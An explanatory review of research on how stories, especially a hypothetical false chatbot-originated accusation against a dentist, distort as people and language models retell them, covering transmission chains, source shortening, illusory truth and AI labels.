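Most chain experiments use written stories and ask for recall. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, had people talk face to face, which is closer to how neighbours talk. They discussed triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed. In each of 15 chains, the first participant spent 18 minutes reading six articles that presented different views of the chemical, then talked with a second participant for as long as they liked. The first then left and a third came in to talk with the second, and so on for up to ten people. The researchers transcribed the conversations and tracked 61 pieces of information through them.

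Levelling, the loss of detail as a story is retold, was severe. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the second position and three reached the end, all of them distorted. Speakers added seven new pieces along the way, two of which also reached the end. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of a message at the start of one chain was missing from the message at the same position in another, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87%. Every chain began with the same articles, but one came to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breast-feeding and another on environmental damage.

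A town is in effect one chain, or a few overlapping ones, so chance may largely determine which version of the Quillby story becomes common there. If a second town heard the same false claim about its own dentist, people there might talk about an injured child while people in Quillby's town talk about fraud.

Moussaïd and colleagues kept this loss of content separate from what they call the signal, meaning whether a message is reassuring or alarming. They classed each sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and fitted a curve to the numbers:

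n(p) = p^−e

Here n(p) is the number of statements at position p as a fraction of the number at position 1, and e measures how fast they disappear. The value of e was 0.96 for positive statements and 0.62 for negative ones. On these curves, the tenth speaker makes about 11% as many positive statements as the first speaker and about 24% as many negative ones. Because negative statements disappear more slowly, they make up a growing share of the message, which becomes more alarming even though it contains fewer alarming statements.

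Much of this depended on who was talking. Most participants made the message more alarming, but some toned it down and others passed on roughly the balance they had received. Those who ended up thinking triclosan was dangerous tended to drop the reassuring statements, and those who thought it safe tended to do the opposite. The correlation was modest, at 0.25. Listeners, for their part, moved towards what they heard:

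new view = old view + s × (signal − old view)

Views run from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous), and the signal is the fraction of a message's positive and negative statements that are negative. In the data, s was about 0.45. A listener who starts at 0.4 and hears a message with a signal of 0.8 would end at 0.58, a little under halfway from 0.4 to 0.8.

The researchers then simulated longer chains in which each speaker shifts the message towards their own opinion. When everyone began with the same opinion, the message gradually came to match it, whatever the first version was. For example, a reassuring message became alarming in a worried group. Even a balanced message in a group with no leaning could end up at either extreme, because small random changes led to larger ones in the same direction.

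If accusations change in retelling the way warnings about chemicals do, a dentist's existing reputation matters a great deal. A story about a popular dentist might become milder as patients add remarks about how careful she has always been. The same story about a newcomer, or someone the town already dislikes, would become harsher. But triclosan was new to the participants, so the researchers could only estimate their starting opinions from their views on chemicals in food and cosmetics. People may well have firmer opinions of a dentist they have met.

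Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, asked whether people retell more frightening subjects differently, and whether seeing the facts again helps. They recruited 154 people for 14 chains of written messages, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles that balanced dangers against advantages. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches. The sixth person saw both the fifth person's message and the four articles in one branch, but only the message in the other. Two more people followed in each branch.

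Messages became more negative as people passed them down the chain, but the increase was statistically significant only for messages about nuclear energy, not for those about food additives. Overall, 74% of the evaluative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. Jagiello and Hills conclude that negativity builds up faster when the subject is frightening.

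The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a direct test found no significant difference between the two rises. The message participants had just read better predicted how negative their own message would be, with people who received a more negative message writing a more negative one. Participants who already knew more about the subject wrote less negative messages and changed their own opinions less.

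Seeing the articles again made the sixth person more accurate. The distortion rate was 61% in the branch that didn't see them and 20% in the branch that did, where the messages also gained new material. But in the nuclear chains, these messages were still more negative than at the start, and not significantly less negative than those in the branch without the articles. That comparison had only seven people in each branch, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

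### After a correction

Quillby needs a retraction, which balanced articles don't provide. Claims tend to keep shaping people's reasoning even after they learn the claims are false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a report and then a retraction of one detail, but many still rely on that detail when they answer questions about what happened. The experiments with a misleading AI-generated article fit this pattern, since a correction on its own reduced the article's influence but didn't remove it.

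Beliefs about a person may be harder to correct because they include a general impression as well as particular facts. Stubbersfield cites research in which negative information influenced impressions of people more than positive information did. A patient could therefore accept that Quillby kept her licence and still feel uneasy about being treated by her. This is an inference from separate findings. Neither the AI-article experiments nor those of Jagiello and Hills measured what people thought of someone after a false accusation was made and corrected.

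Corrections also have to be retold to spread. "She never lost her licence" describes no event and makes sense only to people who have heard the accusation. Bartlett's results suggest that such a sentence would be unlikely to pass through a chain intact, and a teller who kept the gist but dropped the word "never" would be repeating the accusation.

### Who is listening, and who is the story about?

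Fay, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Socially Situated Transmission*, varied the social context in which 425 people passed on a story containing good and bad information. Bad information survived better in every context, but the gap narrowed when participants had a stronger social connection. Laboratory experiments usually use chains of strangers, so they may exaggerate the negativity bias in talk between friends.

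Whether people pass a story on also depends on who it is about. *Psychological adaptations for assessing gossip veracity* (Hess and Hagen, 2006) describes an experiment by McAndrew and Milenkovic in which students were more likely to pass on bad news about strangers and professors, and good news about friends. Quillby's friends would thus be the least likely to spread the accusation, and the most likely would be people who know her only by name and can't tell whether it is true.

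*Who gets blamed?*, a study of the Chinese social network Weibo, found that negativity generally lengthened the chains in which users passed on posts, but that the effect depended on the first comments and on where the users lived. The evidence comes from real sharing, unlike that from laboratory experiments, but the researchers could not control what people saw.

### When people can keep quiet

Stubbersfield, following a proposal by Eriksson and Coultas, divides transmission into three phases: choosing to receive a story, storing and recalling it, and choosing to pass it on. A standard chain tests only the second phase, but a feature that makes a story easier to remember may not make people more willing to share it. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which people recalled social information better than survival information, but were no more likely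 to choose to read it or pass it on.

Acerbi tested the last phase with the same stories and 1,200 new participants. Half the participants said whether they would share each story anonymously on a large network, and the other half said whether they would share it with friends. In both groups, the odds of sharing were nearly twice as high for the negative version as for the neutral one. Threat made no difference. Disgust made no difference to sharing with friends but slightly reduced anonymous sharing.

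Most of the time, though, people chose not to share a story. Out of 1,800 decisions in each group, participants said they would share 482 times anonymously (about 27%) and 322 times with friends (about 18%), and these were only stated intentions. The stories had no personal relevance for them, and Acerbi suggests that concern for reputation held people back further among friends. Both factors would apply differently in Quillby's town, where the story is relevant to anyone who might need dental care and a false accusation could embarrass the person who spread it.

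Other studies suggest that people prefer to pass on good news when they can choose. Van Leeuwen, Parren and colleagues (2018) ran six online studies in the United States for *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions*, and in the first two, people more often chose to pass on positive, calm stories. Research cited in *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* found that the articles *New York Times* readers shared most also leaned positive. These findings are compatible with Acerbi's, which compared negative stories only with neutral ones, because people may prefer negative stories to neutral ones but positive stories to both.

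Ordinary conversation also differs from a chain because a neighbour may hear about Quillby from two people. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* describes an experiment in which people who learnt from two different demonstrators transmitted the material better than those who learnt twice from one. Several tellers could therefore preserve details that a single line would lose. Online, a user can copy the accusation word for word without remembering or understanding it, so levelling need not happen.

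None of these chains began with text from an AI system, and none followed an accusation against a real, named person. Experimenters could easily fill the first gap by starting half of the chains with a chatbot's answer and the other half with a human version of the same claim. The second is harder to fill, because spreading a false accusation about a real dentist would cause the harm under study. A workable compromise would be to invent a dentist, let participants believe she exists, give them the option of saying nothing, and tell them the truth before they go home.

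## How retellers lose track of the source

The man who asked a chatbot about Maren Quillby knows, at that moment, where the story came from. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of participants who discussed a policy with an unlabelled chatbot later identified it as an AI chatbot. The man's neighbour will learn that the story came from a chatbot only if the man mentions it, and he may have forgotten or prefer to leave it out. The chain experiments offer little guidance here, since most of them scored only what happened in a story, not who was supposed to have told it.

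### From "a chatbot" to "a friend"

In 1969 a rumour spread in the French town of Orléans that Jewish shopkeepers were kidnapping young women from fitting rooms. People often credited it to someone well placed, such as a friend's father in the police. After several retellings, the policeman ought to be the father of a friend of a friend of a friend, but each new teller still calls him a friend's father. Altay and colleagues recruited 1,824 people for four studies of how this happens and whether it helps a rumour.

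In the first study, participants imagined a friend warning them of some danger, such as a bear that had escaped from the zoo, and rated how sure they were that the warning was true, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The danger and the friend's source varied from one participant to the next. The table gives the wording for the bear, but the averages cover all four dangers. A second study tested three of the five kinds of source again with new participants.

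| What the friend says | First study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| My father, who works at the zoo, told me | 4.49 | not tested |
| A friend whose father works at the zoo told me | 4.11 | 3.68 |
| A friend told me | 3.43 | 3.30 |
| A friend of a friend whose father works at the zoo told me | 3.33 | 3.19 |
| A friend of a friend told me | 3.28 | not tested |

Attributing the story to a friend whose father worked at the zoo made it more believable than attributing it to an unspecified friend, but adding one more link to the chain cancelled the advantage. In the replication, the advantage fell to 0.38 points, which was not significant by itself, although the difference was significant when the researchers combined the two studies. Citing one's own father worked at least as well, but Altay and colleagues note that people rarely try it, presumably because listeners might know what he does for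 a living.

In the other two studies, participants read a rumour and typed what they would tell their best friend. The friend then asked how they knew. In the larger study, with 694 usable answers, people who mentioned a knowledgeable source usually put it two steps away (163 of 232), and those who mentioned none mostly gave a single step, such as "a friend" or "someone" (342 of 462). Both habits are source shortening, because an accurate teller would have added a link. Participants dropped a knowledgeable source in 36.5% of the cases where they had received one, but invented one in only 3.1% of the cases where they had not. One participant read that, according to a friend of a friend, supermarket milk had given some people a severe infection, and retold it as if the friend of a friend had caught the infection.

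A neighbour who retold Quillby's story accurately would say, "A friend told me that a chatbot told him." If the story follows this pattern, she might shorten that. If she regards chatbots as authorities, she may leave out the friend and say that ChatGPT has it on file. If she doesn't, the chatbot adds nothing to the story, so she may just say, "A friend told me." The second version is worse for Quillby, because the people most likely to leave out the chatbot would be those who thought it a poor source. But none of the sources in these studies was an AI system, so nobody knows which version is more common.

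Tellers also have reasons to be vague about the source. Altay and colleagues suggest that people want credit for useful news but don't want the blame if it turns out to be false, and that attributing it to an unnamed friend or a distant policeman is a reasonable compromise. Naming the chatbot would deflect the blame, but it may also be embarrassing. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, even when disclosure was compulsory. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes what appear to be the same experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, and reports that disclosure made the AI use seem less legitimate. These findings give the man a motive for not mentioning the chatbot, but the experiments did not test whether people act on that motive when they gossip.

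Online, software can shorten the apparent chain of sources. Altay and colleagues point out that someone who reshares a post that a friend shared appears to have found the original directly. Their simulations of longer chains suggest that "a friend told me" becomes the dominant attribution when each person hears a rumour only once.

### Forgetting that it was a machine

Some retellers may leave out the chatbot because they have forgotten it was the source. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, tested whether people spontaneously remember that a statement came from an AI. They used the "Who Said What?" method, which social psychologists developed to find out whether people mentally sort speakers into groups, such as men and women, without being asked to.

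The method uses people's wrong guesses to infer what they remember about a source. Suppose someone reads a fact about volleyball on ChatGPT's site and later can't say which site it was. If she remembers that it was an AI site, she will wrongly guess another AI site, such as Gemini. If she remembers nothing about the source, she is as likely to guess an encyclopedia as another AI site.

Metzger and colleagues told 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz. Participants read short descriptions of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written content. They then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a mock screenshot of one of the sites. After an unrelated task, they took an unannounced test in which they saw the same statements mixed with 42 new ones and said whether each was new or which site it had come from.

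Because half of the sites were AI sites, a person with no memory of the source would still name one about half the time. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. For a statement from an AI site that the participant recognises, the model gives the chance of naming any AI site as:

P = c + (1 − c) × [d + (1 − d) × a]

For statements from AI sites, participants had an estimated 1% chance of remembering the exact site and a 0% chance of remembering only that it was an AI site. When memory failed, they had a 51% chance of guessing an AI site. They would therefore have credited about 51% of these statements to an AI site, the same as if they had guessed every time. For statements from human-written sites, the chance of remembering the exact site was 5% and the chance of remembering only the type of site was 12%, so participants would have credited about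 57% of those statements to a human-written site.

The tiny values of c are the main reason for caution. Participants barely remembered any website, so they may have ignored sources altogether instead of ignoring AI in particular. The estimates of d also have standard errors of 0.06 and 0.05, too large to establish that people remember human sources better. And unlike the participants, who saw 84 pieces of trivia, the man who read the claim about Quillby had asked a question that mattered to him and got an alarming answer. He may remember that answer along with where he was when he read it.

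People forget a chatbot's part in things they cared enough to work on. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans and write a sentence about each solution. Half of the ideas and half of the sentences came from a chatbot, and the rest came from the participants working alone. About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones, and said whether AI had been involved in each idea and each sentence.

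Participants correctly identified the source of an idea 92.4% of the time when they had done everything themselves, 79.3% when the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the sentence, and 64.0% when the chatbot had written the sentence for a human idea. Accuracy was lowest, at 37.7%, when the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had put it into words. The question had only two possible answers, so this is worse than guessing, and most of the errors must have been people taking the chatbot's idea for their own. They were not aware of the problem. Their average confidence in that condition was 80 out of 100, compared with 85 when they had worked alone, and it was not a useful guide to whether they were right. Participants were better at remembering who had written the sentences, with accuracy of at least 79% in every condition.

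This experiment concerns people's own work, and the man is unlikely to believe that he made up Quillby's lost licence. But his situation resembles the worst condition in that the chatbot supplied the content and he reworded it when he told the neighbour. If rewording weakens the memory of a source in the same way, he may later think he heard the story from a patient or read it in the local paper.

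A reteller might even think he had always known the claim. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2024), in *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition*, showed 773 people trivia statements in four experiments and asked which ones they had known before taking part. According to PsyPost's *Does repeated information trick us into thinking we knew it all along*, participants were more likely to claim they had already known a statement if the researchers had shown it to them earlier. Few withdrew that claim when asked where they had learned the fact. A neighbour who says there was always something odd about Quillby's practice may be making the same mistake.

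People can also remember seeing a label that wasn't there. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 150 of the 509 people who had chatted without an AI label reported having seen one. They knew they had talked to an AI system and perhaps assumed it had been labeled. Experimenters who ask people whether they noticed a warning should therefore expect some answers to be guesses.

### How much the label would help

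If the label survived, it would probably help Quillby a little. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) report two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, participants saw 16 headlines in the style of Facebook posts, half of them true, and rated either how accurate they were or how willing they would be to share them. An AI label lowered the ratings by 2.66 percentage points on average, whether or not the headline was true, while the label "False" lowered them by 9.33. The second experiment traced the AI label's effect to an assumption that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained that AI had only improved the style or written a first draft. The answer about Quillby was entirely machine-written, so the label should have its full effect, though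 that effect is small.

Other experiments have mostly found small effects too. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*) showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, half of them with a note that ChatGPT had written it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but didn't change support for it. Similarly, a patient could find the Quillby story slightly less credible because of its source and still book with somebody else. Kim, Lee and Park (2026, *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*) combined 31 studies of news and found that AI labels made articles slightly but significantly less credible.

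Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), however, found that AI labels made no significant difference to persuasion, perceived accuracy or willingness to share. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, they gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments for various policies and credited them to an expert AI model, to a human expert or to nobody. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and nearly everyone in the AI group believed the label. But the word "expert" may have offset some of the distrust. The researchers had also planned their sample to detect a three-point difference in persuasion, so the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Altay and Gilardi found.

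Lin and Zhang (2026) tested posts about science on 433 people and found that disclosing AI authorship made true posts less credible and false posts more credible. If that holds for claims about people, a reteller who mentions that a false claim came from a chatbot could make it more believable. General disclaimers don't seem to help either. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* found that a notice that AI-generated information may be misleading had no effect.

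In all of these experiments, participants could see the label or had just read it. The neighbour hears the claim from a man she knows, and nothing prompts her to doubt it even slightly. The missing label might also make the story more believable. Altay and Gilardi describe earlier research in which labelling some false news as false made people more likely to believe the unlabelled false news, which researchers call the implied truth effect. If people come to expect a label on anything an AI wrote, a story without one may seem to have a human source.

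The man's own doubts may fade as well. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* describes research on health news in which sensational headlines at first made readers sceptical. Over time, readers remembered the content but forgot that they had doubted it, and some came to believe it. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. The article suggests that the effect of warning labels might fade in the same way, though the research did not test AI labels.

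### Hearing it again

Repetition makes a claim more believable, and people may hear the same local story several times. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. In a typical study, people see a set of statements and later rate the truth of those statements and some new ones. After a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, people rated repeated statements 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

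Statements reworded without changing their meaning gained at least as much credibility as exact copies, although only 16 of the 366 results came from tests of rewording. Quillby's story could therefore gain credibility even if each neighbour tells it differently.

Signs that a statement is false can cancel or reverse the effect of repetition. When people first encountered a statement with such a sign, repetition made it less believable on average (−0.18). The drop was larger when the sign was an unreliable source (−0.73) or a phrase such as "it is unlikely that" (−0.57), though these figures rest on only 16 and seven results respectively. Both kinds of sign tend to disappear in retelling, when the teller drops the hedge and shortens the source. Even if they survived, they would probably have less effect in Quillby's case than these numbers suggest. In some of the experiments, participants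 were told that everything a certain kind of speaker said was false, whereas people know that chatbots are often right, and "apparently" is a much weaker warning than "unlikely". Ye and colleagues add that a label about a source's reliability may help only if people recall it when they judge the statement. If Metzger and colleagues are right about how little people recall, such a label would often fail.

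Considering a claim's accuracy when first hearing it works better. The effect of repetition was 0.10 when participants judged whether statements were true the first time they saw them, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task. Some studies suggest that this protection fades after about two days. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found that repetition still increased belief when many of the statements were labelled as advertising, which ought to make people suspicious, but not when people concentrated on accuracy. A patient who asks "Is that true?" on first hearing about Quillby is therefore better protected than one who only knows that the source is poor.

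Source shortening also makes repetition more persuasive by hiding that several reports share a source. Suppose the man tells three people, and each of them tells the same patient that "a friend" said Quillby had lost her licence. The patient seems to have three independent reports, so it would be reasonable for her to take the claim more seriously. Full attributions would have shown her that all three go back to one chatbot answer.

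Nobody appears to have tested whether repetition makes text more credible when readers know it came from an AI. In the nearest experiment, Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, used pictures and found that participants considered repeated images more credible than new ones, whether the images were genuine or AI-generated. This suggests that repetition makes AI-made material more credible, as it does other material, but the experiment doesn't show whether knowing the material's origin would reduce the effect.

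### Do people mention the chatbot?

There also seems to be no study of how often people name the chatbot when they repeat what it told them. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) found that language models tend to strip attributions when they pass on news, but it didn't measure what people do. Altay and colleagues didn't measure this either, because they asked participants directly where the rumour came from, which a listener in conversation may never do, and they excluded the few who still named no source.

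An experiment with an invented dentist could fill this gap too. A week after learning the claim from a chatbot, each participant would talk to someone looking for a dentist. The researchers would record whether the participant mentioned a source unprompted, and only afterwards ask where the claim came from. People who named the chatbot only when asked would have left it out, while those who named something else or couldn't answer would probably have forgotten. A more prominent label on the chatbot's answer might help people who forget, but it could make those who leave the source out even less willing to admit where they got the story.

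## Experiments in which language models retell a story

Experimenters can also run a transmission chain with a language model in place of the participants. They give the model a text and an instruction such as "summarise this", paste the answer into a new conversation with the same instruction, and repeat. The model has no memory of the earlier conversations. Unlike Bartlett's participants, who had to recall a story after putting it away, the model can draw on the whole text while it writes. A person may forget the word "reportedly", but when a model leaves it out, the cause must be the instruction or the habits of wording it acquired in training.

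These chains matter to Maren Quillby because software now does some of the retelling. One tool might summarise an article about dentists in her town, another might rewrite the summary for a newsletter, and a chatbot might condense the newsletter for a patient.

### The first chains, with ChatGPT

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) used the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to repeat five experiments first run with people. They told it to summarise each text and make it shorter, ran five chains of three steps for each experiment, and recorded which details survived.

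One text was the story that Bebbington and colleagues had used, about a young woman flying to Australia. It includes bad events, such as sitting near a man with a nasty cold, and good ones, such as getting a seat in business class. ChatGPT kept about 12 percentage points more of the bad events than of the good ones. It also tended to turn ambiguous events into bad ones, as people had. In one of these events, a man takes an old woman's bag and could be either helping her or robbing her. In retelling a report on an invented running shoe, ChatGPT kept warnings of injury but tended to drop milder complaints and neutral remarks.

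Human participants had remembered gossip and everyday social contact equally well, but ChatGPT kept more of the gossip, which was about a student's affair with a professor. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that the model favoured emotional social material, perhaps especially when it was negative. They attribute all these biases to the human-written training text, which presumably contains a lot of scandal.

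Most of the change came in the first summary, so a single summary, which is what most users ask for, was enough to produce the bias. The experiment is small, though. ChatGPT gave similar answers each time it received the same text, so five chains provided little more evidence than one would have, and most of the experiments relied on a single story. The model is also nearly four years old.

### A hundred retellings by Gemini

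For *Lost Before Translation*, Bijean Ghafouri and Emilio Ferrara ran much longer chains with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They told it to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent" 100 times in a row, and ran 100 chains for each text. Finally, they told the model to share the result with a human reader.

The first text was an invented 195-word news article about a city renovating its libraries. It contained 26 trackable details, of which an average of 8.8 were left at the end. Most of the loss came within the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain and the project's cost usually did too, but the dates survived in only 35% of cases and the council's vote count in 30%. Half of the hedges and people's stated opinions were gone after a single retelling. Quotations and percentages lasted one to three steps. By the end the article was about 50 words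 long, and Gemini had mostly deleted material without replacing it. Asking for a version for human readers restored none of the lost details, since by then the model had only the short text to work from.

People's names survived retelling moderately well, but the people in the library story were minor characters. Quillby is the subject of her story, so her name would probably survive, as the city's name did. Retelling would then reduce a paragraph about her to her name, the lost licence and perhaps the year, dropping the "reportedly" and the colleague's statement that it was all a misunderstanding.

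In a second study, retelling made cautious texts more assertive and bold texts less so, which complicates the expectation that losing hedges makes texts sound more certain. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text on artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same facts in each. The most cautious version called the benefit "speculative" and the boldest called it a "mathematical fact". The versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 on an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, all scored around 4.4, a moderate level of confidence. The cautious texts gained up to 1.78 points and the bold ones lost up to 2.60.

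On this evidence, models would make "some patients speculate that Quillby may have lost her licence" firmer and "it is an irrefutable fact that Quillby lost her licence" less emphatic. The plain sentence "Quillby lost her licence" has no hedges or emphasis to remove, so models might repeat it unchanged. Nobody has tested such a sentence, and the sweetener texts may be a poor guide to it, because a benefit can be likely or modest, while a dentist either has a licence or doesn't.

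Careful writing often starts out hedged, and models tend to make hedged claims more certain when they retell them. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, while another model judged which version sounded more certain. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. When told to report a finding in the style of *The New York Times*, two of the models changed its certainty about 75% of the time. Most of the change in the scientific sentences came at the first rewriting, but in the medical sentences it accumulated over repeated rewritings. A Claude 4.5 model had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Instructions designed to prevent these changes reduced them but did not eliminate them.

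AI assistants can also make a claim more certain when they store it. Some use memory tools, in which a language model condenses conversations into short notes for later use. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave two such tools a tentative remark that someone called Alice had been promoted. Both recorded it as plain fact in all ten trials, whereas a tool that saved the original words did not. Kwon also gave five models differently worded notes and observed which notes they acted on. The models gave much less weight to a claim that came with "probably" or "rumor has it", but most of them treated "reportedly" like a flat statement, perhaps because it implies that a report exists. The scenarios were few and artificial, but the result is a concern for Quillby because writers hedge accusations with words like "reportedly". Even if that word survives, it may do little to protect her.

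### When the model sees several versions

At each step in these chains, the model had only one text to work from. A model that searches the web will often find several, and some may contradict the claim. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated this with four models and twelve facts, each with a false counterpart. In every round, the models wrote short articles from a packet of material in which six items gave the false account and two gave the true one. In one condition, the packet also included the two articles from the previous round. In the other, it included more outside material instead.

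After five rounds, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles when earlier articles were fed back as input, and in 85 of 96 when they were not. But fewer articles endorsed it, 14 with feedback and 22 without. The claim survived as something other people were saying. For example, after one false claim placed a NASA briefing in Houston instead of Washington, a later article reported that "most community posts place the event in Houston". A second annotating model counted fewer false claims, but both differences were in the same direction.

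Results varied between models and between facts. Six of the seven additional articles with the false claim came from one model, Kimi-K2.6. For a false quotation attributed to a speaker called Maas, reusing earlier articles weakened the claim. Totals were high in both conditions partly because Liu supplied so much false material.

The models in the second experiment added attributions, which had disappeared in the library chains. This is probably because they had to reconcile conflicting accounts, and "some say" is the usual way to do that. An article about Quillby might then read "some local sources say she lost her licence, while the register lists her as practising". That sentence is fair, but the next writer can take the whole accusation from it. The attribution may not make a later model more careful either. In Kwon's tests, most models treated a confident claim the same way with or without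 a source.

Liu also tried replacing the false detail in earlier articles with a vague phrase. Across the twelve facts, later articles contained the error about as often as before, because it was still in the outside material. If several pages repeat the story about Quillby, persuading one owner to remove it may achieve very little.

A denial may also have to compete with the accusation for space. In another of their studies, Ghafouri and Ferrara put four arguments about a policy into one text. After 100 steps, arguments that people generally find persuasive kept about 25% of their content, and weaker ones kept about 14%. When each argument was retold alone, the gap nearly disappeared. It is hard to say whether "she never lost her licence" would count as a strong argument. If it counted as a weak one, it would lose content faster in the same text as the accusation than on its own.

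### Bad news kept, strong feeling lost

So far the newer experiments fit reasonably well with the first ones, but they seem to conflict on emotion, because ChatGPT kept bad news in its retellings while Gemini toned down strong feeling.

Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote several posts about someone leaving a job after five years and moving to a new city. One set ranged from a flat announcement to a post with capital letters and tears. On a seven-point scale of intensity, the two most emotional versions dropped more than three points over 100 steps, while the middle one dropped less than one. Those posts were broadly happy, so the results are evidence that strong feeling fades, but not much evidence about negative feeling in particular.

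A second set of posts gave the same news with anger, anxiety, disgust, joy or hope. After 100 steps, a judging model still classed 96% of the anxious posts as anxious, 94% of the angry ones as angry and 89% of the joyful ones as joyful. Only 32% of the hopeful posts were still classed as hopeful, and most of the others had become joyful. Only 4% of the disgusted posts were still classed as disgusted, while 61% were now classed as hopeful. The angry posts became less angry, moving from 1.28 to 2.24 on a scale where 1 is very negative and 4 is neutral.

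The last instruction, to write for a human reader, changed angry and anxious posts more than the previous 100 steps combined. The share of angry posts that still read as angry fell from 94% to 59%, and the share of anxious posts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27%. Most of the rest became hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that mentioning a human reader triggered the model's training to be helpful, which tends to make its writing positive.

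Much of the conflict arises because the experiments measured different things. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted events, such as whether the man with the cold was still in the story. Ghafouri and Ferrara scored how strongly a text expressed a feeling. A retelling can keep an accusation but lose the hostility, as when "that disgraceful butcher Quillby has finally been struck off" becomes "Quillby lost her licence".

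The material also differed. The story about the flight contained both good and bad events, and models tended to keep the bad ones when they summarized it. Each emotional post expressed one main feeling, so models rarely had to choose between negative and other content. The two studies also used different models and instructions, and no experiment has changed these one at a time to show how much each matters. Chain length probably matters least, because much of the change came early in both studies, and disgust was already down to 16% by the tenth step.

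Flattening affects praise as well as blame. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) examined single summaries of product reviews and found that the most common change in framing was from positive to neutral. Most of the models made this change in about 6% to 7% of their summaries, and one made it in 21%. A summary of Quillby's reviews could therefore lose some of her patients' warmth, which might have made a reader doubt the accusation.

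### How the instruction changes the drift

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, compared three instructions directly. They told six models to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. Each combination of model and instruction started from 20 human-written texts, with five chains of 50 steps for each text. The researchers scored every version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length. They then fitted a line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

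final = I + s × initial

If s is near 1, texts end up roughly as far apart as they began. If s is near 0, they all end in about the same place, which the researchers call an attractor. Its position is I / (1 − s) and its strength is 1 − |s|. For example, suppose positivity is measured from −1 to 1, I is 0.4 and s is 0.2. The attractor is then at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.8. A text that starts at −0.9 ends at 0.22, and one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.58. Putting the resulting texts through more chains of the same length would bring both closer to 0.5.

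Looser instructions produced a stronger pull, which was strongest for "continue" and weakest for "rephrase". Both of the looser tasks also led to more positive text than rephrasing did, while rephrasing largely kept positive texts positive and negative ones negative. Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero. An insulting claim about Quillby would probably lose its insults, but "Quillby lost her licence" contains no rude words and would hardly register as toxic in the first place.

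Perez and colleagues also found that many properties of a text kept changing after the first step, whereas Acerbi and Stubbersfield had seen much less change after that point. The difference probably comes from the task, because a model can continue a story indefinitely but has little left to cut when it summarizes a summary.

Changing the style at every step does more damage to facts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 BuzzFeed news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes. GPT-4 had written ten factual questions about each article, and GPT-3.5 tried to answer them from the latest version. It got about 96% right at first and under 60% by the eighth rewriting. The test doesn't show whether a wrong answer meant that the detail had disappeared or that it had changed. The difference matters for Quillby,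 because losing a detail might remove the accusation, while changing one might make it worse.

Translation can reverse who did what. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models repeatedly translate texts out of English and back, for up to 100 rounds. One news item, translated through Thai, reported that a lorry driver was fined after the lorry's load fell off and wrecked a passing car. By the tenth round a bus was fined instead, by the fiftieth the bus was receiving compensation, and by the hundredth a small car was receiving it. The offender had become a victim, and a similar error could turn a witness into an offender. French, German and Dutch caused much less distortion than Thai. Stricter instructions and settings that made the wording less random also reduced it.

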